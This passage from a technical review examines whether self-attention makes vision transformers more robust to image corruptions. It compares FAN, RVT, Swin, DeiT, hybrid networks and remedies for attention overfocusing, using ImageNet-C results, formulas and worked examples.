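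XCiT provides indirect evidence on the role of token attention. Its main blocks use attention between channels instead of between tokens, and small convolutions pass information between neighbouring positions. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, XCiT-S12 (26 million parameters) has an mCE of 51.5, almost the same as the 51.4 of ViT-S with channel self-attention added. The two networks differ in training and other details, but a network evidently doesn't need token attention in its main blocks to reach this mCE.

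In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues changed token attention directly by varying the number of heads while keeping the total number of channels fixed. More heads improved robustness, which fits their picture of several bottlenecks working in parallel, but eventually lowered clean accuracy. They found the best balance at 32 channels per head, though the FAN models they list have 48 or 56. The experiment doesn't compare attention with another token mixer, so it doesn't show how much a network would lose without attention.

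A controlled test would use one backbone and pair each token mixer (convolution or self-attention) with each channel step (an ordinary MLP or ECA). If ECA is useful because of grouping by token attention, it should help the self-attention version more than the convolutional one.

### Channel attention in a robot model

The most direct later use of the bottleneck argument is in robotics. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. It adds channel attention with a sigmoid beside the usual MLP in the small module that connects the vision network to the language model. Daquan Zhou, the first author of the FAN paper, also worked on *StableVLA*.

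They tested the new model on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks in four groups, with ImageNet-C's types of corruption applied to the camera images. The baseline, VLA-Adapter, has the same overall design but an ordinary MLP in the connecting module. The table gives success rates in percent, with the baseline first.

| LIBERO tasks | Clean images | Severity 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 96.0 and 96.2 | 58.5 and 82.0 |
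| Object | 96.8 and 98.8 | 29.3 and 70.2 |
| Goal | 97.4 and 98.0 | 47.3 and 71.9 |
| Long | 94.4 and 93.6 | 26.2 and 45.3 |

Unlike FAN's gains on ImageNet-C, these improvements are far larger than the differences on clean images. On LIBERO, the comparison is not perfectly matched, because Fu and colleagues used published weights for the baseline but trained their own model and tuned some of its settings for each group of tasks. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, they retrained the baseline, and the gains were much smaller. At severity 5, the average number of completed tasks, out of five, rose only from 1.44 to 1.51.

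Fu and colleagues describe the 2022 derivation as a proof that self-attention is equivalent to bottleneck optimization. But their own version, which clusters channels instead of tokens, replaces $\log q(c)$ with the standard cluster probability, keeps the normalization over clusters, and applies the resulting weights in the right direction. Their derivation gives a softmax if each channel must belong to exactly one cluster, and a sigmoid if each channel can belong to any number of clusters independently.

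The sigmoid worked much better. On LIBERO, replacing it with a softmax lowered average success under corruption from 79.1% to 62.8%, and clean-image success from 96.6% to 89.6%. On CALVIN, the softmax version barely worked even on clean images. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation, squeeze-and-excitation and ECA, which use a sigmoid, also had lower corruption error than channel self-attention with a softmax. Fu and colleagues take their result as support for the independence assumption. But without competition between clusters, the mechanism retains little of the grouping that motivated the theory, and the derivation gives no basis for predicting which version would be more robust.

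## Overfocused attention and its instability

Softmax attention puts no limit on how much weight one token can receive, so every token in an image can attend to the same few others. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, found that trained transformers often do this, which they called token overfocusing, and that noise changes which tokens get the attention. Overfocusing is therefore a reason why attention might hurt under corruption, despite the possible benefits of low-pass filtering and visual grouping.

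### Vertical lines in the attention map

An attention map is the $N \times N$ matrix of weights $A_{ij}$. Row $i$ contains the weights that token $i$ puts on each token, and column $j$ contains the weights that token $j$ receives. In an overfocused map, most of the weight lies in a few columns, which look like vertical lines in a plot. If each token attends only to itself, the rows are just as concentrated, but the map isn't overfocused, because each row puts its weight in a different column.

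Guo and colleagues worked mainly with two networks: FAN-B-Hybrid, a 50-million-parameter version of FAN with some convolutional layers, and RVT-B, a 92-million-parameter transformer designed for robustness. In the last layer of FAN-B-Hybrid, the attention maps of 196 tokens had a few strong vertical lines, and Gaussian noise moved these lines to different columns. Their *Supplementary Materials* (2023) show the pattern growing stronger from the seventh of 16 layers. The pattern was more severe in RVT-B, where attention often rested on fewer than five tokens.

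They defined overfocusing informally, by how the maps look, but they did measure how much the maps change. The cosine similarity of two sets of attention weights $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the weights have the same proportions and 0 if they fall on entirely different tokens. For example, if noise changes a row from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the similarity is 0.31. Guo and colleagues compared the clean and corrupted maps in all layers, without averaging the heads, for images across ImageNet. The similarities were very low for the original FAN-B-Hybrid and much higher after they applied two remedies.

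### Token-aware average pooling

The first remedy, token-aware average pooling (TAP), blends each token with its neighbours before the attention layer. It has $K$ parallel branches. One leaves the tokens unchanged, and each of the others averages a small window of tokens that lie $d$ steps apart, where the dilation $d$ runs from 1 to $K - 1$. With a 3 × 3 window, dilations of 1, 2 and 3 spread nine tokens over squares that are 3, 5 and 7 tokens wide. A small predictor with two convolutional layers computes a weight $w_{i,d}$ for each branch at each token, and the output is

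$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_{d=0}^{K-1} w_{i,d}\,\text{Pool}_d(x)_i.$$

For the noisy third token in $x = (1, 1, 3, 1)$, the branch that leaves tokens unchanged gives 3, and the branch that averages three tokens gives 1.67. If the predictor gives these branches weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the token becomes 2.2. Guo and colleagues used four branches, which added about 2% to the computation in each attention layer.

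### The attention diversification loss

The second remedy, the attention diversification loss (ADL), changes training and leaves the architecture alone. It penalizes a network when different tokens have similar rows of attention weights. It first sets every weight below $\tau/N$ to zero, which gives the rows $\hat{A}_i$, and then compares each row with their mean $\bar{A}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\hat{A}_i \cdot \bar{A}}{\lVert \hat{A}_i \rVert\,\lVert \bar{A} \rVert}.$$

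Training adds this loss, averaged over all layers, to the usual classification loss. With 196 tokens, comparing each row with the mean takes 196 comparisons, while comparing every pair of rows would take 19,110.

With four tokens and $\tau = 2$, the threshold is 0.5. If every row is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), only the 0.7 is kept, all rows equal the mean, and the loss is 1. If each token instead puts the 0.7 on itself, the mean is 0.175 in every position and the loss is 0.5. With 196 tokens, the same diagonal pattern would have a loss of 0.07.

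The threshold matters because many tiny weights can add up. Suppose each of 196 tokens puts 10% of its attention on itself and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Although each token attends most to a different token, the loss is 0.60 without the threshold. With the threshold, it is 0.07.

### What the remedies gained

The table shows normalized mCE for both networks. The last column estimates each version's mCE from its clean accuracy, assuming that each extra point of clean accuracy lowers mCE by three points. This rate comes from the three smaller CAFormer networks and is only a rough guide for other designs.

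| Network | Clean accuracy | Normalized mCE | Expected from clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 | 46.1 | |
| + 3 × 3 average pooling | 83.6 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| + 5 × 5 average pooling | 82.7 | 45.5 | 49.7 |
| + TAP | 84.3 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| + ADL | 84.0 | 44.4 | 45.8 |
| + TAP and ADL | 84.3 | 43.7 | 44.9 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 | 46.8 | |
| + TAP | 83.0 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| + ADL | 82.6 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
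| + TAP and ADL | 83.1 | 44.7 | 45.3 |

TAP lowers mCE by about as much as its gain in clean accuracy would predict, so it may simply make the networks better at recognizing objects. ADL, by contrast, lowers mCE by 1.6 to 1.7 points with almost no change in clean accuracy. Plain 3 × 3 pooling before attention lowers mCE by 0.5 points and clean accuracy by 0.3. Like Qian and colleagues' experiments with blur, this suggests that attention alone does not provide all the smoothing that would be useful.

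Together, the remedies also lowered mCE from 48.5 to 46.6 in DeiT-B and from 54.4 to 51.9 in Swin-B. The gains are consistent, so they are probably not due to chance, but their size is less certain because Guo and colleagues compared settings on ImageNet-C itself. ADL's gain on FAN-B-Hybrid was 1.0 point at $\tau = 1$, 1.7 at $\tau = 2$ and 0.6 at $\tau = 3$.

In FAN-B-Hybrid, TAP and ADL together lowered normalized error by an average of 5.3 points on noise, 1.5 on blur, 2.0 on weather and 2.5 on digital corruptions. Zhang's widest blur filter also helped ResNet-50 most on noise. Smoothing could explain why TAP helps most on noise, but ADL has no smoothing step and, used alone, also helped most on noise (3.8 points).

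### Do unstable maps cause the errors?

Guo and colleagues argue that overfocusing makes attention fragile and that fragile attention causes errors. Alternatively, corruption may damage the features first. Attention layers compute their weights from those features, so the attention maps would change even if that change did little further harm.

ADL provides the best evidence that attention maps matter because it acts directly on them, but it changes more than their stability. After training with ADL, the maps had a diagonal pattern in which each token kept most of its own information. Guo and colleagues only hypothesize that this pattern stabilizes attention. A token that always attends to itself has a stable row in the map whatever the image contains, so ADL may stabilize attention partly by making it depend less on the image.

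Stability alone is not enough for robustness. The weights of a spatial MLP do not depend on the input, so their clean-to-corrupted similarity is 1, yet MLP-Mixer makes more errors under corruption than a comparable ViT. ConvFormer's convolution weights are equally stable, but it has a higher mCE than CAFormer.

The severity of overfocusing does not predict corruption error well either. RVT-B is more overfocused than FAN-B-Hybrid and 1.3 points less accurate on clean images, but its mCE is only 0.7 points higher. At three points of mCE per point of clean accuracy, the difference in accuracy alone would account for a gap of about four points. This is weak evidence against overfocusing as a major cause of errors, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

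Guo and colleagues also tested TAP in different layers of FAN-B-Hybrid. Applying TAP to the first 30% of layers, where overfocusing is mild, lowered mCE by 0.4 points, and applying it to the remaining 70% lowered mCE by 1.1. They took the difference as support for their explanation, but the second group has more than twice as many layers, so the gain per layer is nearly the same in both.

Another training method from the same group stabilizes the features instead. In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023), a small second network learns to choose the 10% of patches whose replacement by random noise disturbs the classifier's features most. The classifier learns to keep its features close to those of the clean image:

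$$\min_F \max_C \; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{class}}(x) + \lambda L_{\text{align}}(x, \hat{x})\big],$$

where $F$ is the classifier, $C$ chooses the patches, and $L_{\text{align}}$ measures the distance between the clean and corrupted features. In one example, the similarity of the attention maps rose from 0.43 to 0.91 in the smallest RVT. On ImageNet-C, mCE fell from 46.1 to 44.5 for FAN-B-Hybrid and from 46.8 to 45.7 for RVT-B.

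The choice of patches mattered. FAN-B-Hybrid's mCE was 45.6 with randomly chosen patches and 45.8 with corrupted training images but no alignment. The method also lowered FAN-B-Hybrid's error by 1.3 points on the 12 corruptions other than noise, so the gain does not come only from training on noise. But the training aligned features, so the maps' stability may be a by-product of stable features.

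Unstable features are also common in networks without attention. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Suppress and Diversify* that fewer features stayed stable under corruption in the deeper layers of ResNet-18. They then zeroed either the more stable or the less stable half of the channels in the network's first stage and retrained only a linear classifier on clean images. The network lost less accuracy under corruption when it kept the more stable half. This is more direct evidence that instability causes errors, although a smaller loss can also reflect lower clean accuracy.

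The training method selects stable filters in the first stage and adds altered copies of them. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, but clean accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%. For a tiny ViT on a 100-class version of the benchmark, mCE barely changed (76.2 to 76.1), so the method offers little help with attention.

A direct test for transformers, requiring no new training, would run a corrupted image through the network with the attention maps from its clean copy, and a clean image with the maps from its corrupted copy. If unstable maps cause many errors, the first swap should recover much of the accuracy lost to corruption, and the second should cause much of the same loss on clean images.

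### Limiting the attention a token receives

Doubly stochastic attention rules out severe overfocusing by construction. Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, proposed it for transformers. It requires each column of weights to sum to one, as well as each row,

$$\sum_j A_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_i A_{ij} = 1,$$

so every token receives the same total attention. Sinkhorn's algorithm exponentiates the scores and then alternately divides each row and each column by its sum until both conditions nearly hold. *Attention that does not Explain Away* (2020) uses a single round of the same two steps, which does not fully equalize the columns.

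In the running example $x = (1, 1, 3, 1)$, with all learned matrices set to 1, softmax attention gives the noisy token 3.1 of the 4 units of attention. The column constraint cuts this to 1. The second token's weight on the noisy token falls from 0.71 to 0.07, and the second token's output falls from 2.42 to 1.13, much closer to the clean value of 1.

Column sums also determine how much noise is left when a network averages its tokens at the end. With fixed weights and independent noise, as in the earlier noise-averaging formula, the average of the attention outputs has noise variance

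$$\frac{s^2}{N^2}\sum_j c_j^2,$$

where $c_j$ is the sum of column $j$. If all 196 tokens attend equally to the same five, the remaining standard deviation is 45% of the original, because every output contains the same noise. With equal column sums it is 7%. Skip connections reduce the difference, but overfocusing still wastes much of the benefit of averaging.

It is unclear how often softmax attention breaks the column condition. Sander and colleagues found that softmax attention maps become close to doubly stochastic during training, which is hard to reconcile with strong vertical lines unless networks or layers differ. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) shows one head in the first layer of a ViT where softmax attention concentrates on a few tokens and doubly stochastic attention spreads more evenly.

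*Your Attention Matters* compares five kinds of attention in a seven-layer ViT: softmax attention; doubly stochastic attention; sigmoid attention, which converts each score to a weight separately; cosine attention, which compares only the directions of queries and keys; and linear attention. The datasets are small: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 32-pixel images, and Imagenette, a 10-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell lists accuracy on clean images, with fog only in testing, and with fog in both training and testing.

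| Attention | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 88.6, 67.0, 81.5 | 65.0, 33.5, 52.0 | 77.0, 63.0, 73.0 |
| Sigmoid | 87.3, 61.5, 76.5 | 57.5, 24.0, 40.0 | 68.0, 49.0, 63.0 |
| Linear | 89.1, 68.0, 1.0 | 55.0, 21.5, 1.0 | 76.0, 58.0, 73.0 |
| Cosine | 88.9, 64.0, 81.9 | 62.0, 32.0, 48.4 | 75.2, 56.0, 69.0 |
| Doubly stochastic | 88.0, 67.2, 84.0 | 59.2, 29.0, 48.5 | 75.3, 63.5, 75.2 |

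*Your Attention Matters* concludes that doubly stochastic attention is the most robust, because it usually retains the largest share of its clean accuracy. Its clearest lead comes when the training images are also foggy, a setting that ImageNet-C's rules exclude. When only the test images are foggy, it beats softmax by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on Imagenette but trails by 4.5 on CIFAR-100. Each result comes from a single run, so the two small leads could easily be chance. Linear attention's 1.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests a failed run or a reporting error, since always guessing the same class would give 10%.

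On some datasets, the networks being compared also differ in more than their attention, because each kind of attention has its own tuned settings. On Imagenette, the doubly stochastic network has tokens twice as wide as the softmax network's and a channel MLP eight times as wide. On CIFAR-100, where the two networks' listed settings differ only in those specific to the attention, the softmax network retained more of its accuracy under test-time fog (51.5% against 49.0%).

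The choice of fog is another problem for the overfocusing account. Early trials with Gaussian noise showed little difference between the five kinds of attention, so the later experiments used fog. If limiting the attention on each token prevents noise from spreading, doubly stochastic attention should have helped with Gaussian noise. ADL had the opposite pattern in FAN-B-Hybrid, reducing error most on noise and raising it by 0.9 points on fog.

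### Subtracting attention

*Inhibited Self-Attention* addresses a different problem: attention in a standard ViT often spreads over the background instead of focusing on the object. It computes a second set of weights, the softmin, which is largest where the scores are lowest, and subtracts it:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \max\big(\text{softmax}_j(s_{ij}) - \alpha\,\text{softmin}_j(s_{ij}),\; \epsilon\big),$$

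where $s_{ij}$ are the attention scores, $\alpha$ is a learned strength that starts at 1, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Each row is then rescaled to sum to one.

With the scores (1, 1, 3, 1) and $\alpha = 1$, this puts almost all the weight on the third token and gives an output of 3.00. If that token is a noise spike, the result is worse than with softmax. But training can change the scores. In the last layer of the trained network, the scores varied less than in a standard ViT, where attention concentrated on a few tokens. The weights were also more balanced across tokens on the object. Among the most strongly attended areas, the share of attention on the object was over 25 percentage points higher than in the standard ViT.

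Inhibited attention also had a lower relative mCE on ImageNet-C than standard attention in both ViT-S and DeiT-S. Clean accuracy barely changed, at 79.0% against 78.9% for ViT-S and 80.1% against 79.9% for DeiT-S, averaged over three runs each. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, accuracy rose by 1.0 points for ViT-S and 0.7 points for DeiT-S. Robustness therefore doesn't require attention to spread evenly over the image, and which tokens receive attention may matter more than how many do.

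## Hybrid networks and the reach of attention

An attention layer can only combine information from tokens within its range, and the content of those tokens depends on earlier layers. CAFormer, for example, uses convolution in its first two stages, so its lead over ConvFormer comes from attention that is both late and global. Attention might help more or less in another position or over a shorter range.

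### Why convolution usually comes first

Hybrid networks use attention in their later stages mainly to reduce computation. For a 224-pixel image, each head of a global attention layer would compute 9.8 million weights in the first stage of a four-stage network, but only 38,416 in the third. *FastViT* (Vasu, Gabriel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much attention slows a network on a phone, starting from a small network with convolution in all four stages.

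| Stages with attention | Clean accuracy | Time per image (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.9 | 1.3 |
| Last | 79.9 | 1.5 |
| Last two | 81.0 | 3.7 |
| None, with added 7 × 7 convolutions | 79.8 | 1.4 |
| Last, with added 7 × 7 convolutions | 80.6 | 1.6 |

Attention added about one point of accuracy in each stage, but it took 0.2 ms in the last stage and 2.2 ms in the third. Larger convolution kernels achieved most of the third stage's accuracy gain and took 0.1 ms.

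Another reason is that early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which depend on neighbouring pixels. *Visformer* (2021) reports that self-attention works poorly on very fine grids and that 3 × 3 convolutions help only on those grids. Zhou and colleagues used their grouping theory to argue that attention would bring little benefit in early layers, because groups of similar tokens appeared mainly in the later layers of their networks.

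### Attention at the end of each stage

Park and Kim argued in 2022 that attention belongs at the end of each stage, not only at the end of the network. They removed one unit at a time from trained networks and measured the drop in accuracy. In ResNet, removing a convolution at the beginning of a stage lowered accuracy more than removing one at the end. In Swin, removing a channel MLP lowered accuracy most at the beginning of a stage, and removing an attention layer lowered it most at the end.

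AlterNet is a hybrid made by replacing every other convolution block in a convolutional network with an attention block, starting from the end. When another attention block no longer improves accuracy, the next one goes at the end of an earlier stage. Later stages also get more attention heads. In a ResNet-50 trained on the small images of CIFAR-100, attention in the last stage raised accuracy significantly. One attention block at the end of the second stage also helped, but two or more in the third stage lowered accuracy.

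AlterNet was more accurate than the convolutional networks on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images, and it also outperformed ResNet on ImageNet-C. Park and Kim show these corruption results only as plots. They chose where to place the attention blocks by clean accuracy and did not compare AlterNet under corruption with a network with the same number of attention blocks elsewhere. The results therefore support adding some attention to ResNet but don't show that the end of a stage is the best place for robustness.

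Removing a single block is also a questionable way to learn what it does. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced an attention layer's output with its average over a set of images. They then applied a change of the same size with its channels shuffled. If both do equal damage, the cause is probably the layer's position, because the shuffled change is unrelated to what the layer computed. In DeiT-S's first layer, the real replacement lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, and the shuffled one lowered it by 10.1.

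They summarized the difference as a content share, which is 0 if the shuffled changes reproduce the damage of every block and 1 if the differences are as large as the damage. The share was 0.91 in DeiT-S but 0.24 in Swin-T overall and 0.44 in Swin-T's last two stages. When they measured the rank of the correct class instead of accuracy, the share in those two stages rose to 0.94. Swin's late attention layers probably compute something useful, but the drop in accuracy after removing one is a poor measure of how much.

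### FAN with and without early attention

Zhou and colleagues built two forms of FAN. FAN-ViT uses attention throughout, while FAN-Hybrid starts with two stages of convolution blocks from ConvNeXt and uses FAN blocks after that.

| Size | Parameters (millions), ViT and Hybrid | Clean accuracy, ViT and Hybrid | Normalized mCE, ViT and Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 28 and 26 | 82.5 and 83.6 | 47.7 and 47.8 |
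| Base | 54 and 50 | 83.6 and 83.9 | 44.4 and 45.2 |
| Large | 81 and 77 | 83.9 and 84.3 | 43.3 and 43.0 |

At matched sizes, early attention barely improves performance under corruption. The largest difference is 0.8 points, which is smaller than the gap between two published scores for the same FAN-B-Hybrid model (45.2 here and 46.1 in Guo and colleagues' experiments).

The hybrids are more accurate on clean images, but this advantage doesn't carry over to corrupted ones. FAN-B-Hybrid and FAN-L-ViT both have 83.9% clean accuracy, but the ViT's mCE is 1.9 points lower. The ViT also has 60% more parameters, so attention in the early layers may not be the reason. The two designs also differ in their first layers and grid sizes, and the small hybrid uses about a quarter more computation than the small ViT.

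There seems to be no 2025 or 2026 study that varies which stages use attention and reports results on ImageNet-C. The closest evidence on where to place attention is older and comes from the experiments that led to RVT, one of the two networks in which Guo and colleagues studied overfocusing.

### The component study behind RVT

*Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) changes one part at a time of DeiT-Ti, a ViT with 6 million parameters. The last column below estimates mCE from clean accuracy alone, using a straight line through DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S (79.9% clean accuracy, mCE 54.6). On this line, mCE falls by about 2.1 points for each point of clean accuracy gained.

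| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | Normalized mCE | Expected from clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.2 | 71.1 | |
| Window attention | 69.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 |
| One attention head instead of three | 69.0 | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| Eight attention heads | 73.9 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| Convolution in the channel MLP | 73.9 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Convolutional patch layer | 73.6 | 69.2 | 68.1 |
| Attention between neighbouring pixels in the patch layer | 74.9 | 69.6 | 65.3 |
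| Average of all tokens for classification | 72.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |

Adding a depthwise convolution to the channel MLP helped most. The resulting network has an mCE 2.7 points lower than the eight-head network's, with the same clean accuracy. Putting attention in the patch layer, the earliest possible place, gave the best clean accuracy but an mCE more than four points worse than the line predicts.

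Mao and colleagues also moved some of the 12 attention blocks to finer or coarser grids. The first column gives the number of blocks on grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 tokens.

| Blocks per grid | First patch (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Normalized mCE | Expected from clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 12, 0 (DeiT-Ti) | 16 | 72.2 | 71.1 | |
| 0, 0, 10, 2 | 16 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 65.5 |
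| 0, 2, 10, 0 | 8 | 73.8 | 76.4 | 67.7 |
| 0, 2, 8, 2 | 8 | 76.4 | 71.5 | 62.1 |
| 2, 2, 8, 0 | 4 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 68.5 |
| 2, 2, 6, 2 | 4 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 62.1 |

Every layout with attention on the finer grids has an mCE eight to ten points worse than expected. Putting two attention blocks on the 28 × 28 grid raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points but made mCE about five points worse. Putting two on the coarsest grid improved both measures.

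The finer grids also require smaller patches, so attention may not be the cause. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that larger patches made convolutional networks more robust. A 4-pixel patch layer can cut independent pixel noise only fourfold, compared with 16-fold for a 16-pixel patch. But CAFormer and FAN-Hybrid have low corruption error even though they also begin with small patches and fine grids, which they process with convolution. A plausible explanation is that attention on a fine grid must compute its weights from tokens that are still very noisy, whereas convolution can first combine neighbouring tokens with fixed weights.

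RVT combines a convolutional patch layer, the 0, 0, 10, 2 layout, more attention heads, convolution in the channel MLP, and averaging before the classifier. The small version has the same 22 million parameters as DeiT-S, but its mCE was 50.1 rather than 54.6 and its clean accuracy was 81.7% rather than 79.9%. At the base size, mCE was only 1.2 points lower.

### Global and window attention

The usual example of window attention reducing robustness is Swin-T compared with DeiT-S. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DeiT-S classified 58.1% of corrupted images correctly and Swin-T 55.4%, although Swin-T was better on clean images (81.3% against 79.9%). The larger Swin-B likewise does better than DeiT-B on clean images but worse on corrupted ones.

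Zhou and colleagues blame the softmax, which makes a token attend to something even when its window holds nothing useful. Suppose a window holds four patches of sky with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2, and that noise caused the 2. The noisy patch gets 71% of the weight. If the token could also reach a patch of the object with a score of 4, the noisy patch would get only 11%.

No experiment tests this mechanism directly. It should matter most in Swin-T's first stage, where a window covers 28 × 28 pixels, or 1/64 of the image. In the last stage the whole grid fits into one window, so attention is global. A direct test could add an empty token to every window, so that attention weight could go to it instead of to the other tokens. If the explanation is right, the empty token should help Swin more than DeiT.

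Mao and colleagues' window experiment tests attention range more directly than the comparison between DeiT-S and Swin-T, because the rest of the network stayed the same. Windows raised DeiT-Ti's mCE by 5.8 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 3.1 points. Mao and colleagues took the higher mCE as a sign that limiting attention harms robustness, but the drop in clean accuracy is enough to explain the whole increase. The network with one global attention head had almost the same clean accuracy and a higher mCE. Shorter range made DeiT-Ti less accurate overall, with no sign of extra damage under corruption.

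Swin-T's weakness is different because it comes with better clean accuracy. The 2, 2, 6, 2 layout has as many blocks per stage as Swin-T but uses global attention, and it produces a similar pattern. Its mCE is 9.5 points above the estimate from clean accuracy, compared with about 10 points for Swin-T. PVT-Small is also weak on corrupted images. Like Swin-T, this four-stage transformer starts with small patches, but its tokens attend to a coarser copy of the entire grid instead of a window. It matches DeiT-S on clean images (79.9%), but its mCE is 66.9, worse than Swin-T's 62.0.

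In *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this weakness without changing the attention layers. They let neighbouring patches overlap, so that each token also includes some pixels from around its own patch, and they added a depthwise convolution to the channel MLP. Both ideas came from PVT's successor, which is much more robust than PVT. The table gives normalized mCE, with the best amount of overlap for each network in the second row.

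| Version | DeiT-S | Swin-T | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 54.6 | 62.0 | 7.4 |
| Overlapping patches | 52.4 | 56.1 | 3.7 |
| Convolution in the channel MLP | 52.4 | 55.3 | 2.9 |
| Both | 52.3 | 54.1 | 1.8 |

Together, the changes removed three quarters of the gap. The convolution also affects range somewhat, because it passes information across window borders. Overlapping patches alone removed half the gap, though they act before the first attention layer and can't extend its reach. Swin-T's clean accuracy rose by only 0.4 points with the overlap, too little to explain a 5.9-point fall in mCE. Retraining may account for part of the gains, since the original networks appear to be the published ones.

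Small patches and the lack of early convolution therefore explain Swin-T's weakness better than its windows do.

Park and Kim's experiments suggest that attention can benefit from a shorter range. Their AlterNet uses window attention, and they also trained small ViTs on CIFAR-100 in which each token attends only to a square centred on itself, without fixed window borders. On a grid of 8 × 8 tokens, a 5 × 5 square gave lower error than global attention on both training and test images. A 3 × 3 square, which covers only the nearest neighbours, had about the same clean test error as the 5 × 5 one but was significantly less robust on CIFAR-100-C. The advantage of 5 × 5 over global attention may not hold on ImageNet, where a ViT can learn from far more images which distant tokens to ignore.

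## Attention and convolution compared corruption by corruption

Most of the comparisons so far average over all corruptions, which can hide opposite effects on noise and blur. The low-pass account predicts that attention helps most against noise, because averaging tokens can't restore detail that blur has removed.

The appendix of the FAN paper by Zhou and colleagues lists accuracy under 16 corruptions for 24 networks. The table shows two pairs of these networks. "Lead" is the attention network's accuracy minus the convolutional network's, in percentage points.

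| Corruption | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Lead | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT-B | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frost | 42.3 | 60.7 | 18.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 0.6 |
| Impulse noise | 36.8 | 55.0 | 18.2 | 64.8 | 63.5 | −1.3 |
| Snow | 38.5 | 55.1 | 16.6 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 42.2 | 57.2 | 15.0 | 65.5 | 64.9 | −0.6 |
| Shot noise | 41.0 | 54.7 | 13.7 | 63.7 | 61.2 | −2.5 |
| Contrast | 51.7 | 63.7 | 12.0 | 69.9 | 68.2 | −1.7 |
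| Glass blur | 27.2 | 38.1 | 10.9 | 39.2 | 43.6 | 4.4 |
| Motion blur | 42.1 | 52.6 | 10.5 | 59.6 | 56.7 | −2.9 |
| Speckle noise | 50.3 | 60.8 | 10.5 | 66.7 | 65.7 | −1.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 42.2 | 51.7 | 9.5 | 55.2 | 55.1 | −0.1 |
| Defocus blur | 40.1 | 48.9 | 8.8 | 52.9 | 52.2 | −0.7 |
| Fog | 53.9 | 61.1 | 7.2 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 |
| Pixelation | 51.2 | 58.3 | 7.1 | 64.6 | 61.7 | −2.9 |
| JPEG compression | 59.3 | 64.0 | 4.7 | 68.9 | 66.9 | −2.0 |
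| Saturation | 69.2 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 76.2 | 74.6 | −1.6 |
| Brightness | 71.6 | 73.6 | 2.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 | −1.6 |

### DeiT-S and the retrained ResNet-50

The ResNet-50 here was trained with the DeiT recipe, and its clean accuracy is within a point of DeiT-S's. DeiT-S is more accurate on all 16 corruptions. Its lead can only be small on brightness and saturation, where both networks keep about 90% of their clean accuracy. But the lead is uneven even relative to the number of errors ResNet-50 makes, since DeiT-S makes 32% fewer errors on frost and only 7% fewer on brightness.

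The large leads on noise fit the low-pass account. The equally large leads on frost and snow fit it less well, because frost covers the photograph with ice patterns that span many neighbouring patches, and averaging those patches removes little of the ice.

The leads are probably too large overall. The ResNet-50 entries average 47.5%, but the table's printed average is 50.6%, so the entries are about 50 points short in total. The printed average is more plausible because it implies a gap of 7.5 points, the same as in Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch runs. If the error is spread evenly, every lead is about three points too large. If it is concentrated in a few columns, such as frost and impulse noise, most of the largest leads could disappear.

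The DeiT-S entries in the table look sound. Tian and colleagues report DeiT-S's error on each corruption as a percentage of AlexNet's, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's errors, so DeiT-S's accuracy can be calculated from the two. On Gaussian noise, for example, DeiT-S's error is 46.3% of AlexNet's 88.6%, or 41.0%. That gives an accuracy of 59.0%, compared with 57.2% in the table. The calculated accuracies are within 2.6 points of the table's on all 13 corruptions that both cover.

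### DeiT-B and ConvNeXt-B

Compared with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of the same size, DeiT-B is slightly worse on all four kinds of noise and leads by only about half a point on frost and snow. Its one clear lead is on glass blur. ConvNeXt-B has no attention either, so the lack of attention alone doesn't explain why ResNet-50 was so weak on noise, frost and snow.

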